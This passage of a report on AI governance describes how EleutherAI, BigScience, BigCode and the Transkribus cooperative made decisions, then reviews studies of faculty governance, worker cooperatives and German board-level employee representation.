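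This control is also easier to escape than control over chips, because the code is open and users who disagree with the core team can copy it and maintain their own version. EleutherAI lets volunteers organise independent projects, and it sometimes asks them to lead official ones when its staff are too busy.

### BigScience and the French supercomputer

BigScience grew out of an offer of public computing power. In late 2020 and early 2021 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, discussed the French supercomputer Jean Zay with representatives of GENCI and IDRIS, the public bodies that build and operate it. They decided to use it to train a very large language model in the open. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project started after GENCI awarded it a compute grant. The application had promised openness, inclusion and responsibility.

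BigScience ran from January 2021 to a final workshop in May 2022, and more than 1,200 people registered. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. An interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the organisers first sent 200–300 targeted invitations, then opened registration to everyone. They made a particular effort to find people outside their own networks, for example in South America.

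The participants divided into working groups, which grew in number from ten to 30. Some designed the model or prepared its training data, while others worked on testing, engineering, ethics or law. Each group had several chairs, and all the chairs met online every two weeks. The groups were supposed to decide by consensus. Before moving on, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by the decision or had relevant expertise, as Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues explain in *BigScience* (2022). Participants made many technical decisions in public comments on proposed code changes.

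The project's fixed slot on the public supercomputer made this difficult and limited the groups' choices almost as much as a manager's deadline would have. Ideally, one group would have settled the rules for using data before others looked for sources, cleaned the texts and analysed them. But the training data had to be ready when the chips became available, so the groups did much of this work at the same time.

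### How the ethical charter was adopted

BigScience's charter of values is a good example of how the project made decisions. Participants working on ethics and law had to write something that people from dozens of countries could accept. They allowed people to rank the values differently as long as they did not treat any of them as less important. They also distinguished lasting values, such as inclusivity, from values that supported the lasting ones and could change, such as working across disciplines.

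The drafters alternated between meeting live every two weeks and commenting in writing. The meetings mattered because discussions about values became emotional. Few people took part early on, but interest grew once there was a first draft to react to.

The drafters then sent the final version of the charter to the project's participants in a questionnaire. The questionnaire left less room to argue about individual points, but it reached people who had no time for long discussions about ethics. Akiki and colleagues do not say how many people replied or how much support the charter needed. The working groups later applied the charter's values to their own work, and BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that restricts harmful uses.

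A charter suits this process because people can easily revise it later. Choosing a model's design is harder, since reversing the choice halfway through training wastes weeks of computing power. The modelling groups ran experiments to compare designs, but if they still disagreed when the training slot arrived, someone had to choose.

### Hugging Face's last word

That person was Wolf, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer. Linåker and colleagues report that he had final authority over decisions and that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Most of the company's employees took part in BigScience, and between 12 and 45 people worked on it full-time.

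Akiki and colleagues, who include Wolf, call BigScience "very bottom-up and consensus based". However, they acknowledge that Hugging Face often committed its own resources when a deadline approached, and they doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those resources. Two Hugging Face employees, one of them full-time, managed the overall programme.

These accounts are compatible. If the working groups usually agreed, Wolf would rarely have needed to overrule anyone, and most participants would have experienced the project as run by consensus. How often he did so is not publicly known. A final say can matter even when nobody uses it, because groups that know who will decide in a deadlock may adjust their proposals in advance.

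Hugging Face had authority over BigScience because it had paid staff, access to the supercomputer and the recognised right to make final decisions. It did not own the project, which never became a legal entity. This informality made it easier for employees of other companies to join, since many did not need their managers' formal approval. But BigScience could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as licence fees, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part.

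The EleutherAI developer whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed thought BigScience had suffered from being run "by committee", which took a lot of time and produced compromises. This is one person's opinion, from an organisation that prefers a strong core team, but BigScience's closing survey gives it some support. When asked what they would change, most respondents wanted somewhat more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier. They rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. Only 24 people replied, about 2% of those registered, so the survey is weak evidence about everyone else.

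### BigCode's written rules

In September 2022 Hugging Face and the business software company ServiceNow announced BigCode, a successor to BigScience that would build models for writing computer code. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), a steering committee headed by one leader from each company organised the project, set its research strategy and oversaw the working groups.

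The card also describes how to settle a dispute over, say, whether to remove a certain kind of file from the training data. The participants first try to settle it among themselves. If they fail, the leader of the working group guides further discussion. The steering committee can then contribute its views and, as a last resort, break the tie.

BigCode was more selective than EleutherAI. Participants needed a professional research background and time to commit, and they needed the steering committee's approval to start a new working group. By May 2023 it had 675 participants. BigCode trained its first model, SantaCoder, on ServiceNow's chips and the larger StarCoder on Hugging Face's.

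These rules make it much easier to see who held power than it was in BigScience, but they don't distribute that power more widely. The card describes no way for participants to elect or remove the steering committee. It also doesn't specify which of the two companies would prevail if they disagreed, though their separate collaboration agreement may have.

BigCode let programmers outside the project check whether its training data included their code and ask to have it removed. The project removed a first batch of code before releasing an expanded version of the dataset in December 2022. Removal requests gave an individual programmer more direct influence over the model than most BigScience participants had over BLOOM, although they covered only the programmer's own code.

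*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes BigCode's next model, presents the governance card as an example for other open projects to adapt. Publishing such a card takes little work, and BigScience's participants would probably have benefited from one because they would have known from the start that their sponsor could overrule them.

### What openness achieved

Because they were open, both communities attracted people whom a company would probably not have hired. Few of EleutherAI's early members had academic experience in AI, and BigScience included lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Akiki and colleagues identified 365 people who contributed directly to BigScience's published results. The 308 whose location they established lived in 38 countries. But the largest national group lived in the United States, English dominated the discussions, and most survey respondents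 worked mainly with other computer scientists.

EleutherAI was also unusually open about its reasoning. Anyone could read and search most of its discussions, including those about failed experiments, which laboratories normally keep private. BigScience published its results and shared working documents, but outsiders could not read its invitation-only Slack chat.

Working in public caused problems for EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues report that others took its ideas and published them without credit, which is especially hard on volunteers whose main reward is recognition. EleutherAI could consider the risks of a model before releasing it, but it could not check every message on a public server for dangerous information. Leahy wanted Conjecture to be able to keep such information private.

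Explaining decisions in public made EleutherAI's organisers only partly accountable. Readers could see the reasons for a decision and criticise it, but they could not replace the organisers or make them respond. Unlike the Transkribus cooperative, neither EleutherAI nor BigScience gave members formal votes on the leadership.

### Unequal time and unpaid work

Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions from only about 30% of BigScience's 1,200 registered participants, so influence was less widely shared than the registration figure suggests. Active contributors also gave unequal amounts of time. If 12 people worked full-time at 40 hours a week, they supplied as many hours as 480 volunteers giving one hour each. The full-time workers could also attend more meetings and follow more of the 30 groups, so they would usually know more when a decision came up.

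Hughes and colleagues estimate that employees of BigCode's two sponsors contributed as much time as six full-time workers, and that volunteers contributed at least as much. If engineers earned $150,000 a year each, the volunteers' work over the roughly seven months from BigCode's launch to the release of StarCoder would have cost at least $525,000 in salaries. Contributors named on the research paper received credit and a T-shirt, but BigCode paid the crowd workers who labelled its data a total of $39,000.

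Most respondents to BigScience's survey had joined because they wanted to learn or believed in the project's goals. Nearly 70% said they would take part in a follow-up, and none ruled it out. Several EleutherAI volunteers got very good jobs through their experience there. But unpaid work excludes people who cannot afford it, and a project can quickly lose volunteers who have better offers, as EleutherAI did in 2022.

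### Dependence on sponsors and the problem of dismissal

Donors and sponsors supplied the chips for all three projects, and each project had few alternatives if its supplier withdrew. A public grant has some advantages over a company's gift. GENCI had no product to sell, and BigScience had to state its values when it applied. But the grant came with a strict timetable, and a company still controlled daily contact with the machine's operators. Hugging Face also had a business interest in open models because its platform hosts them. That interest mostly matched the volunteers' aims, which may be why no serious conflict became public.

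Volunteers are much harder to dismiss than employees. If the volunteer preparing French texts stops answering messages a month before training starts, the group has no salary to withhold or contract to end. The other members can wait, do the work themselves or try to find a replacement. EleutherAI often faced a milder version of this problem, as volunteers gradually lost interest or delivered their work late. Moderators could remove someone from a chat server for bad behaviour, but this would not get a dataset finished.

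When contributors to BigScience failed to deliver, Hugging Face could assign its own employees to the work. This kept the project moving but increased the sponsor's influence each time. A community that cannot dismiss or replace people who fail to deliver tends to depend more on whoever can pay for substitutes.

Removing leaders was no easier, as neither community is known to have had a procedure for dismissing a chair or organiser whom most participants had stopped trusting. Participants could leave and take their skills with them, as many EleutherAI contributors did in 2022, but they could not easily take the donated computing power, because the donors had made their agreements with the people who stayed in charge. EleutherAI's institute can now dismiss its employees and executive director, but only through its managers and board.

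### What the communities do in 2026

GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest openly available language model when it came out in February 2022, but by the end of that year it was tied for sixth. BigScience ended as an organised project in 2022. It produced BLOOM, the 1.6-terabyte dataset used to train BLOOM, and at least 16 papers, and it led to BigCode and several other collaborations.

EleutherAI has lasted longer, partly because it stopped trying to build ever-larger models once other organisations began to release them. As of late 2026, it has 15 full- and part-time staff and works with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. They study how models learn, maintain open datasets and software, and develop safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify. The Discord server is still public and does not sharply separate employees from volunteers, but EleutherAI asks people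 new to AI research mainly to observe.

Volunteers can still start projects at EleutherAI. A conversation in the server's off-topic channel led to a mentored research programme in August 2025, which the organisers ran without a budget. EleutherAI reports that more than 500 people applied, 142 were accepted and 99 were still active at the end. Ten of the 12 projects continued past the first week, and the programme had led to at least four workshop papers by the time the organisers were preparing a second edition in 2026. About 70% of participants stayed active to the end, which is high for unpaid work, but the programme lasted only five weeks and accepted fewer than a third of applicants.

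EleutherAI also gives computing power and grants to other research groups, and has distributed more than $1 million to community projects, according to its *Building the Global Research Community*. It says it wants these groups to set their own agendas and become independent, and several have. But EleutherAI now chooses which groups to support, much as CoreWeave and Google once chose to support it.

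## Transkribus: an AI platform owned by its members as a cooperative

Transkribus is an online service that uses AI to turn images of historical documents, many of them handwritten, into searchable, editable text. Archives, universities and amateur historians use it to read material such as court records and baptism registers. The organisation that runs it, READ-COOP, belongs to its members, who can elect and dismiss its board. Contributors to EleutherAI and BigScience never had that power over their leaders.

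On average, Transkribus misreads about 5% of the characters in a handwritten text. Users can correct the results and train their own models for a particular script or language without programming or running their own servers.

Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of READ-COOP in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. They searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. Most of them sat on READ-COOP's board, and only one of the paper's two reviewers approved it, so the paper's figures are more trustworthy than its praise for the cooperative.

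### From European grants to a cooperative

The European Commission paid for Transkribus through two research projects. The first ran from 2013 to 2015 and cost €2.4 million. The University of Innsbruck led the second, which cost €8.2 million and ended in June 2019. By then the service had more than 20,000 registered users but no further grant to keep it running.

Günter Mühlberger, who led the second project, had suggested a cooperative in the 2015 grant application. Members of a cooperative can sell their shares only at face value, so nobody can speculate on them. He also wanted an organisation that was open to new co-owners but could still do business, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Transkribus becomes European Cooperative Society*. Advisers on university start-ups were less keen, because the usual route was a limited company in which the university took a stake.

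READ-COOP held its founding meeting on 1 July 2019, the day after the grant ended. It is a European cooperative society, a type of company whose founders must come from more than one EU country. It needed only €30,000 in capital, which came from the first members' shares and from contracts to transcribe documents for clients such as the national archives of Finland and the Netherlands. The university also let it use offices and computers in its first months.

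By February 2026 READ-COOP had 271 members in 37 countries, and Transkribus had more than 500,000 registered users, according to InovaCoop's *Radar da Inovação*, a Brazilian publication on cooperatives. In October 2024 READ-COOP employed 36 people, equivalent to about 21 full-time staff. Terras and colleagues report that staff costs fell to 70% of revenue in 2024, but they do not give the revenue figure. If each full-time post cost €60,000 a year, revenue would be about €1.8 million.

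### Shares, votes and surpluses

READ-COOP's *Statutes* (2022) allow any person or organisation that could use the service to apply for membership. The board decides on applications, and rejected applicants can appeal to the general meeting, where members vote. Individuals need one €250 share and institutions need at least four. Members also pay an annual fee of 25% of their shares' cost, according to READ-COOP's *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus*.

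The EU regulation on European cooperative societies allows weighted voting instead of the usual one vote per member. At READ-COOP, an individual has one vote however many shares they buy. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to a maximum of five votes for 20 shares, which cost €5,000.

Organisations that support the cooperative's purpose but cannot use the service, such as research funders, can join as investing members. They need far more shares than other members for the same number of votes (over 1,000 for five votes), and together they cannot hold more than 25% of the votes.

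The general meeting elects directors for up to three years and can dismiss them early. It also approves the annual accounts, sets membership fees and adopts the principles of business policy and strategy. Most decisions need a simple majority. Members who together hold a tenth of the votes can demand an extra meeting or add an item to the agenda.

READ-COOP first puts at least 15% of any surplus into a reserve, until the reserve reaches €30,000. The board can then propose a refund to members in proportion to their shares, purchases or work. READ-COOP keeps the rest for its own purposes, and it tells applicants that members do not earn profits. Shares pay no interest. A departing member gets back the price of their shares, less a portion of any losses, but has no claim on the reserves.

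### Staff, budget and models

When it registered, READ-COOP announced that "the final say is with the General meeting of all members". In daily business, this means members can replace the people who make the decisions. The board plans staffing and appoints the executive directors, and employees report to those directors. Members do not vote on individual appointments or dismissals.

Early in 2024, after several years of growth, READ-COOP reduced its workforce. It had 22.7 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2023 and 20.8 the following October. Terras and colleagues present this as a way to bring staff costs down from 85% of revenue. They do not mention a vote by members or employees. Members who objected could have called an extra meeting and dismissed the directors, but that would have been drastic over the loss of about two full-time posts.

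Executives also need the board's approval for any contract worth more than €50,000, or more than €4,000 a month if the payments recur. A computing contract at €5,000 a month would therefore need approval from the board but not from the members. Members vote on the accounts after the year has ended, and the statutes do not list the coming year's budget among the matters they decide.

Decisions about models are more widely shared. READ-COOP's staff build the large general models. Before programming a new feature, they interview members about their needs, run surveys and test designs with members. Members can advise but are not known to vote on which model comes next. Users can train specialised models without anyone's permission, and by October 2024 Transkribus offered 230 models for others on the platform to use.

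Members with good data probably have more influence over the large models than their votes alone give them. READ-COOP trained Dutch Demeter I, a model for Dutch handwriting, on 18 million words from members including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch National Archives. An institution's millions of transcribed words can make a model possible, so a historian without data has to persuade others to help, however good the idea.

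### Owned by users

A cooperative is owned and governed collectively, either by the people who use its service or by the people who work there. Users generally want low prices and useful features. Workers also care about pay, job security and how managers treat them, and in a worker cooperative they elect the board that appoints those managers.

READ-COOP belongs to its users. Employees may also join, and in October 2024 seven employees and two freelancers were members. Even if all 36 employees had been members, with one vote each, they would have held at most 14% of the votes. The people who pay for transcription could therefore outvote employees on whether to lower prices or raise wages.

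Staff can have representatives on the board. In October 2024, two of the five directors were employees: Andy Stauder, the managing director, and Florian Stauder, the employees' representative. As managing director, Andy Stauder could hardly act as a check on management. His term ended in May 2025 and Florian Stauder became one of two executive directors, so it is unclear who now represents ordinary staff.

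User ownership suits this service well. In 2024, 45% of members were private individuals and 37% were universities, libraries and archives, but nearly all of them presumably want accurate transcriptions at a reasonable price. Hansmann would expect such similar interests to make voting easier. Members still differ in some ways. One asked whether READ-COOP gives priority to large national archives or to small museums and private users, and individuals owned only 10% of the shares despite being the largest group.

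### How many members take part

Terras and colleagues report the attendance at each annual general meeting.

| Year | Members | Present or represented | Share of members | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 34 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 87 | 49 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 113 | 41 | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 147 | 58 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 209 | 61 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 255 | 75 | 29% | 41% |

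The paper calls this level of participation exceptional, and it is high for a cooperative. The paper cites an older study of British consumer cooperatives, in which at least 95% of members took no part in governance. But the 42% average it emphasises weights the small early meetings equally with the recent ones. More members attend than in 2020, but the proportion who attend has halved.

Low turnout matters most for the largest decisions. Under the statutes, a merger, dissolution or change of legal form needs three quarters of the votes cast, although the law may add further requirements. Terras and colleagues write instead that READ-COOP could not become a conventional business or accept a buyout unless every co-owner agreed. The statutes also require members with half of all votes to be present, but if they are not, a second meeting can decide regardless of attendance. At 2025 turnout,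 about 30% of all votes would then be enough. The statutes still protect well against a takeover, because no buyer can acquire more than five votes and the board must approve any transfer of shares.

A survey in autumn 2023 gives some idea of what members think, though only 34 people replied and more than half of them had joined in the first 18 months. Almost all said membership made them feel engaged. 62% said a cooperative structure makes technology providers more transparent, but only 21% said it makes them more effective. About a quarter did not know how READ-COOP planned to reinvest its profits. One member thought the meetings sometimes seemed "a bit like a marketing event".

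Members have strong formal powers to hold the board to account. An outside cooperative association audits the accounts, a tenth of the members can demand written answers within four weeks, and the general meeting can appoint someone to take directors to court. Terras and colleagues describe no case in which members dismissed a director or voted down a proposal. This may be because the board consults members early, as it did before changing its prices, or because few members want to challenge the board when the service works.

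The larger gap is between members and everyone else who uses Transkribus. In *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos (2025) analyse the platform and its models as a cultural commons, a shared resource that a community looks after. They suggest how Transkribus and future AI cooperatives should govern themselves, using eight principles from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage such resources. One principle is that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. READ-COOP meets it for its 271 members but not for most of the 500,000 account holders, who cannot attend members' meetings. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, and an institution's membership can cover 15 people, but an individual who wants a vote still has to pay €312.50 in the first year.

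Even members can export only their documents and transcriptions, not the models, which run only on READ-COOP's platform. READ-COOP does not publish the models' code because it fears that large AI companies would copy it and drive the cooperative out of business. EleutherAI's users, by contrast, can copy its software and carry on without it. READ-COOP's fear is reasonable, but keeping the code secret makes it harder for dissatisfied members to leave, so their votes matter more.

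### What an investor would get

An investor who put €10 million into an ordinary company worth €10 million would own half of the enlarged company and normally have half the votes. At READ-COOP the same money would buy 40,000 shares and at most five votes. The shares would earn no interest and could not rise in price. Few investors would accept this, and in a crisis READ-COOP has few sources of money except its members, who could buy more shares.

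Members cannot supply much money. If 45% of the 271 members are individuals with one share each, and every institution holds 20 shares, annual fees would bring in less than €200,000. That would pay for about three full-time employees at €60,000 each. READ-COOP therefore relies mainly on transcription fees for income, and it ended free unlimited use in 2020.

The usual explanation for this difficulty in attracting investors is that they want control in proportion to their capital, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the limit on profits matters at least as much. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic for shares that normally carry no vote, because those shares could become far more valuable. A cooperative that limits both votes and returns offers investors neither proportional control nor the chance of a large gain.

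Developing frontier AI also takes far more money. The European grants for Transkribus came to €10.6 million, or roughly $12 million. OpenAI raised $17.9 billion between 2015 and 2024, about 1,500 times as much. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 total $70.7 billion, which equals the entire public investment in Transkribus about every hour and a half.

READ-COOP could manage with so little because reading old documents is a narrow task and it could build on existing work. It adapted its most advanced recognition system from TrOCR, a model other researchers had published, and trained it on members' transcriptions. A cooperative can afford this kind of work, but general-purpose models are improving at the same task. *State of Transkribus*, the board's opening session at READ-COOP's 2026 user conference, was about how to respond to them. If customers leave for a general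 chatbot, the cooperative will lose revenue just when it needs to invest.

### Grants, non-voting capital and shared data centres

Grants have the best record, since one funded the creation of Transkribus. The European Commission paid for the risky early research, as an investor might have, but didn't ask for votes or profits in return. Terras and colleagues want research funders to make grant holders consider shared ownership before they turn a project into a company, which would cost funders very little. But they acknowledge that READ-COOP may be an outlier because it had large grants, university support and an early lead over competitors. A cooperative also needs paying customers by the time its grant ends.

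Non-voting capital would let investors share in profits without gaining control. READ-COOP's statutes already allow the board to accept such money, including through silent partnerships, in which an investor receives part of the profit but does not manage the business. The money could pay for a new model or more servers. Investors would need to expect a profit, however, and paying them would leave less to reinvest. They might also ask for a contractual veto over prices or large purchases, which would give them some of the control that the share rules deny them.

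Public bodies could also take a minority stake. Scholz and Tortorici argue in *Cooperative AI?* that AI requires so many resources that cooperatives are effectively shut out, and that relying on members' own money often excludes the people a cooperative wants to help. They suggest offering cities stakes without control in exchange for resources and legitimacy. READ-COOP could already accept a city as an investing member, and the 25% limit would keep public investors from outvoting users. However, a city that pays for most of the servers could still have great influence by threatening to withdraw its funding.

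Several cooperatives could instead share a data centre. *The Other AI* (Andi, 2026) compares this to rural electricity in the United States, where private companies saw too little profit in building lines to remote areas. A 1936 federal law helped communities build their own grids, and by 2023 there were 831 electricity distribution cooperatives serving 42 million people. The example shows that cooperatives can run expensive infrastructure when a government helps to finance it. But power lines last for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the cooperatives would have to keep raising large sums to replace the chips.

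It would also have to divide its chips. Andi suggests serving local businesses and education first and selling what is left. That would suit a group of small cooperatives with modest needs, such as transcribing documents or running existing models. If one of them wanted most of the chips for months to train a large model, the others would have to vote to go without them.

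## Universities, worker-owned firms and employee directors: the measured effects of voting

No known controlled study compares AI laboratories under different kinds of governance. Fan and Nguyen compare the legal designs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but do not measure results. The closest cases with measured results are universities, where professors vote on appointments; worker-owned firms; and companies whose employees elect some of the directors. Several studies of these cases rely on changes in the law or in market prices that the firms did not choose, so their results are easier to trust than those of a simple comparison.

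### How professors choose their colleagues

When an American computer science department hires a professor of machine learning, a committee of professors reads the applications and invites a few candidates to give talks. The department votes, and a dean normally has to approve its choice. The new professor then has about six years to build a record. Outside experts assess the work, the tenured professors vote again, and the university either grants tenure or ends the appointment. The university can dismiss a tenured professor only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency, and usually only after a hearing before other professors.

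The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) holds that faculty should have "primary responsibility" for some decisions, including those about teaching, research and the choice of colleagues. In its view, administrators can veto these decisions but should rarely do so. AAUP (2021) compared this standard with actual practice in a national survey.

Research money usually comes from outside the university. A professor applies to a public agency or a foundation, a panel of scientists from other institutions scores the proposal, and the agency decides what to fund. In AI, the grant pays for doctoral students and some compute. A professor whose dean dislikes a project can still find money for it, whereas FAIR's researchers could get chips only from Meta while they worked there. But panel review takes months, and it can leave an idea unfunded if most reviewers doubt it.

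In an academic AI group, the professor who won the grant makes decisions almost alone. She chooses the doctoral students, divides the computing power and can end a project, and the students have no vote. A university therefore combines collective decision-making among professors with managerial decision-making inside each research group.

Tenure makes it easier for professors to hire well. If a department could dismiss its weakest members each year, those members would have reason to vote against candidates better than themselves. Masten (2024), in *Faculty Privilege*, offers another explanation for why professors have security and authority that almost no other employees have. He argues that they face hold-up, in which an employer takes advantage of work that an employee can't carry to another job. He attributes this to the mix of research and other duties in their jobs, and to how the academic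 market values scholars. For example, a professor who spends five years building a degree programme may publish less and get fewer outside offers, which would let the university cut her pay. A promise of secure employment would do little to protect her if administrators alone decided when it applied, so professors also need authority over appointments and dismissals.

*Faculty Privilege* supports this with surveys of governance and publication rates from 1900–1940 and 1975–2014, in which research and faculty authority tend to go together. An AI researcher who spends years on secret models may face a similar problem, because she cannot publish the work that would impress another employer. This could matter a great deal to less famous researchers, though it hardly matters to stars, who have many offers.

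Professors won some of these rights through protest. In the AAUP's early years, the University of Utah dismissed several professors, and others resigned in protest. The administration then accepted a faculty proposal that gave professors a far greater voice in most academic decisions, including dismissals, according to AAUP's *College and University Governance*. OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, but they won only the reversal of one decision, not a procedure for later disputes like Utah's. A laboratory could give staff a hearing before their peers without adopting tenure. Such a hearing would have given Timnit Gebru a chance to answer Google's criticisms before she lost her job.

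### Academic decisions and managerial decisions

Economists disagree about whether faculty control makes universities better. McCormick and Meiners (1988), in *University Governance*, found that American institutions performed worse where faculty controlled more of the decisions. They measured control using an AAUP survey from around 1970, and they treated budget decisions much like appointment decisions.

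In *Faculty Participation in University Governance and the Effects on University Performance* (2001), the economist William Brown separated academic decisions, such as appointments and the curriculum, from managerial ones, such as budgets. Universities performed better where faculty had more control over academic decisions and worse where they had more control over managerial ones. Brown argued that a single measure of faculty control combines these opposite effects. For example, if academic control adds two points to a university's score and managerial control subtracts three, a study that combines them will show a net loss of one point. Readers could then wrongly conclude that professors should have less say over academic decisions too.

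Both studies report correlations from a single period, so they do not show what would happen if a university changed its rules. Administrators tend to give more influence to well-qualified faculty, which could produce Brown's result for academic decisions even if voting had no effect. This tendency explains the result for managerial decisions less easily, because excellent professors should also have gained influence over budgets.

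Universities have since moved towards the division of authority that Brown's results favour. According to the AAUP's survey, faculty authority has grown over recent decades on departmental matters and shrunk on institution-wide decisions such as budgeting (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, 2021). Some AI laboratories have a similar, informal division. Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that AI staff can influence hiring and press leaders to keep their promises, but that the leaders control the budgets for training models.

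For a laboratory, Brown's distinction suggests letting researchers vote on appointments, promotions and standards for publication, and leaving the total compute budget to executives. Dividing the chips among projects is harder to assign to either group, because it requires both a scientific judgement about which idea is better and a managerial one about what the laboratory can afford. Brown's results can't settle who should decide. Universities mostly avoid the problem by sending the scientific question to outside reviewers. A laboratory would find it difficult to do the same without revealing its plans to people who may work for rivals.

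### Plywood mills in bad years

Professors control some decisions but do not own the university. Workers did own some plywood mills outright in the US Pacific Northwest, and these mills competed for decades with ordinary mills making the same product. *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) compared the two kinds of mill to test whether worker-owners respond differently when business is bad.

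The study covered 41 mills in Washington State in even-numbered years from 1968 to 1986. Eleven were cooperatives, 21 were unionized conventional mills, and nine were non-union conventional mills. No mill was large enough to affect the price of plywood, so a fall in the price was an outside shock to all of them. The table shows the study's estimates, converted to the effect of a 10% fall in the price of plywood with the price of logs unchanged.

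| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −9.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% | −9.1% |
| Conventional, with a union | −1.9% | −3.7% | −7.0% | −18.2% |
| Conventional, without a union | +0.2% | −7.3% | −6.1% | −15.1% |

The figures for mills without a union are very uncertain because there were so few such mills. The contrast between cooperatives and unionised mills is much clearer. If a cooperative and a unionised mill each had 100 workers and a payroll of $1 million, the price fall would reduce the payroll to about $900,000 in the cooperative and $880,000 in the unionised mill. The savings would be similar, but the cooperative's members would all keep their jobs and take a pay cut of about 9%, while seven workers at the unionised mill would lose their jobs.

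These results also contradict an early theory of how worker-owners behave. If members care only about income per person, a higher price gives them a reason to shrink the workforce so fewer people share the gains. Craig and Pencavel found that when the price rose 10%, the cooperatives' output rose about 9% and the number of jobs hardly changed.

Sharing losses this way suited the mills. Members earned the same hourly pay whatever their job, and some rotated between jobs, so a cut affected everyone alike. An AI laboratory that cut all salaries by 9% to avoid layoffs might quickly lose its best-known researchers to a rival. Workers with few other offers have more reason to accept such a cut.

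### Survival in Uruguay

Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, compared how long worker-managed and conventional firms lasted in Uruguay. Burdín counted a cooperative as worker-managed only if it started with at most one hired employee for every five members, because hired employees have no vote.

Burdín used monthly social security records for 29,125 firms that started between 1997 and 2009, including 223 worker-managed ones. By the end, 40% of the worker-managed firms had closed, compared with 53% of the others. Some of this gap reflected size, as most conventional firms started with fewer than six workers and tiny firms close more often. Worker-managed firms also paid less payroll tax. After leaving out the tiny firms and adjusting for tax, he found that the hazard of closure, the chance that a surviving firm closes in the next short period, was 29%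 lower for worker-managed firms. If 10 in 100 conventional firms closed in a year, about 7 in 100 similar worker-managed firms would.

The records do not include the reasons for closures, so a successful firm that another company bought might count as a failure, although Burdín thinks this was rare. A larger problem is that nobody assigned firms to one type or the other. People who start a cooperative may be more committed to keeping it open, and their firms might have lasted longer under any rules.

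When the sample still included the tiny firms, Burdín found that the hazard was 46% lower for worker-managed firms in services, but not significantly different in manufacturing or transport. Service firms usually need less equipment than firms in those sectors. The study is therefore good evidence that workers can run a lasting firm, but weak evidence that they could finance a frontier laboratory, which needs billions of dollars' worth of chips to train large models.

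### Members who will leave

Lenders may hesitate to finance a worker-managed firm because its members could raise their own wages before repaying the loan. Members may also be reluctant to fund investments themselves, because an investment costs them money now but may pay off after they have left. This is known as the horizon problem. A member who expects to leave soon has a reason to vote for higher pay and against an investment, even one that would be very profitable over twenty years.

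Suppose members can earn 5% a year on their savings elsewhere. The firm proposes buying a machine that costs each member $1,000 and yields a fixed amount every year from then on, but members stop receiving this income when they leave. A member who will stay for T years breaks even only if the machine's yearly return is at least 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻ᵀ).

| Years the member expects to stay | Yearly return the member needs |
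|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 8% |

An investor who could sell her stake at a fair price would accept a 5% return. If most members expect to leave within five years, they would vote down a machine that returns 15%, even though that is three times what their savings would earn.

The remedy is to let members own shares that they can sell at a price reflecting the firm's future profits, so that they receive their part of those profits when they leave. Plywood workers could sell their shares, but Craig and Pencavel concluded from the prices that membership had been extremely profitable. New members had therefore paid too little for their shares, and those who left did not recover the full value of what they had helped to build. According to a survey that Burdín cites, fewer than 10% of Uruguay's worker-managed firms had individual shares. The country's worker-managed firms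 survived well anyway, perhaps because so many were service firms that had little to invest in.

AI laboratories have largely solved the horizon problem for their staff by giving them shares they can sell. An Anthropic engineer who plans to leave next year still gains if the company buys chips that will pay off in 2032, because buyers will pay more for her shares now in expectation of those profits. The problem remains where shares have no clear price, as at DeepSeek before it took outside money, or where members get back only what they paid, as at Transkribus. But saleable shares also give employees the same financial interest as investors. If a staff vote is meant to restrain a company that is growing too fast, these shares make employees less likely to vote for restraint.

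### Germany's 1994 reform

Codetermination, which is common in Europe, gives employees a legal right to elect some of their company's directors without owning the company. The size at which a company must have employee directors ranges from 25 employees in Sweden to 1,000 in France and Luxembourg, according to worker-participation.eu's *Board-level employee representation*.

German stock corporations have two boards. The executive board runs the company, while the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay and approves major decisions such as large investments. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. In larger ones they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie.

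Until 1994, German stock corporations of almost any size had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform ended this requirement for companies that registered on or after 10 August 1994 and had no more than 500 employees, but older companies had to keep their employee directors. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) treated this as a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides similar firms almost at random, in *Labor in the Boardroom*. For example, a company with 200 employees that registered in July 1994 still had to have employee directors ten years later, while one of the same size that registered that September could not have any.

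The researchers compared companies that registered within two years of the cutoff. Older companies might differ because of their age, so the researchers also compared limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. They found no sign that owners had hurried or delayed registration to get the rule they preferred.

Wages hardly changed. Companies with employee directors paid comparable workers between 0.4% and 2.3% more than other companies did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The main comparison rules out an increase above 4%. Workers also did not receive a larger share of what their companies produced.

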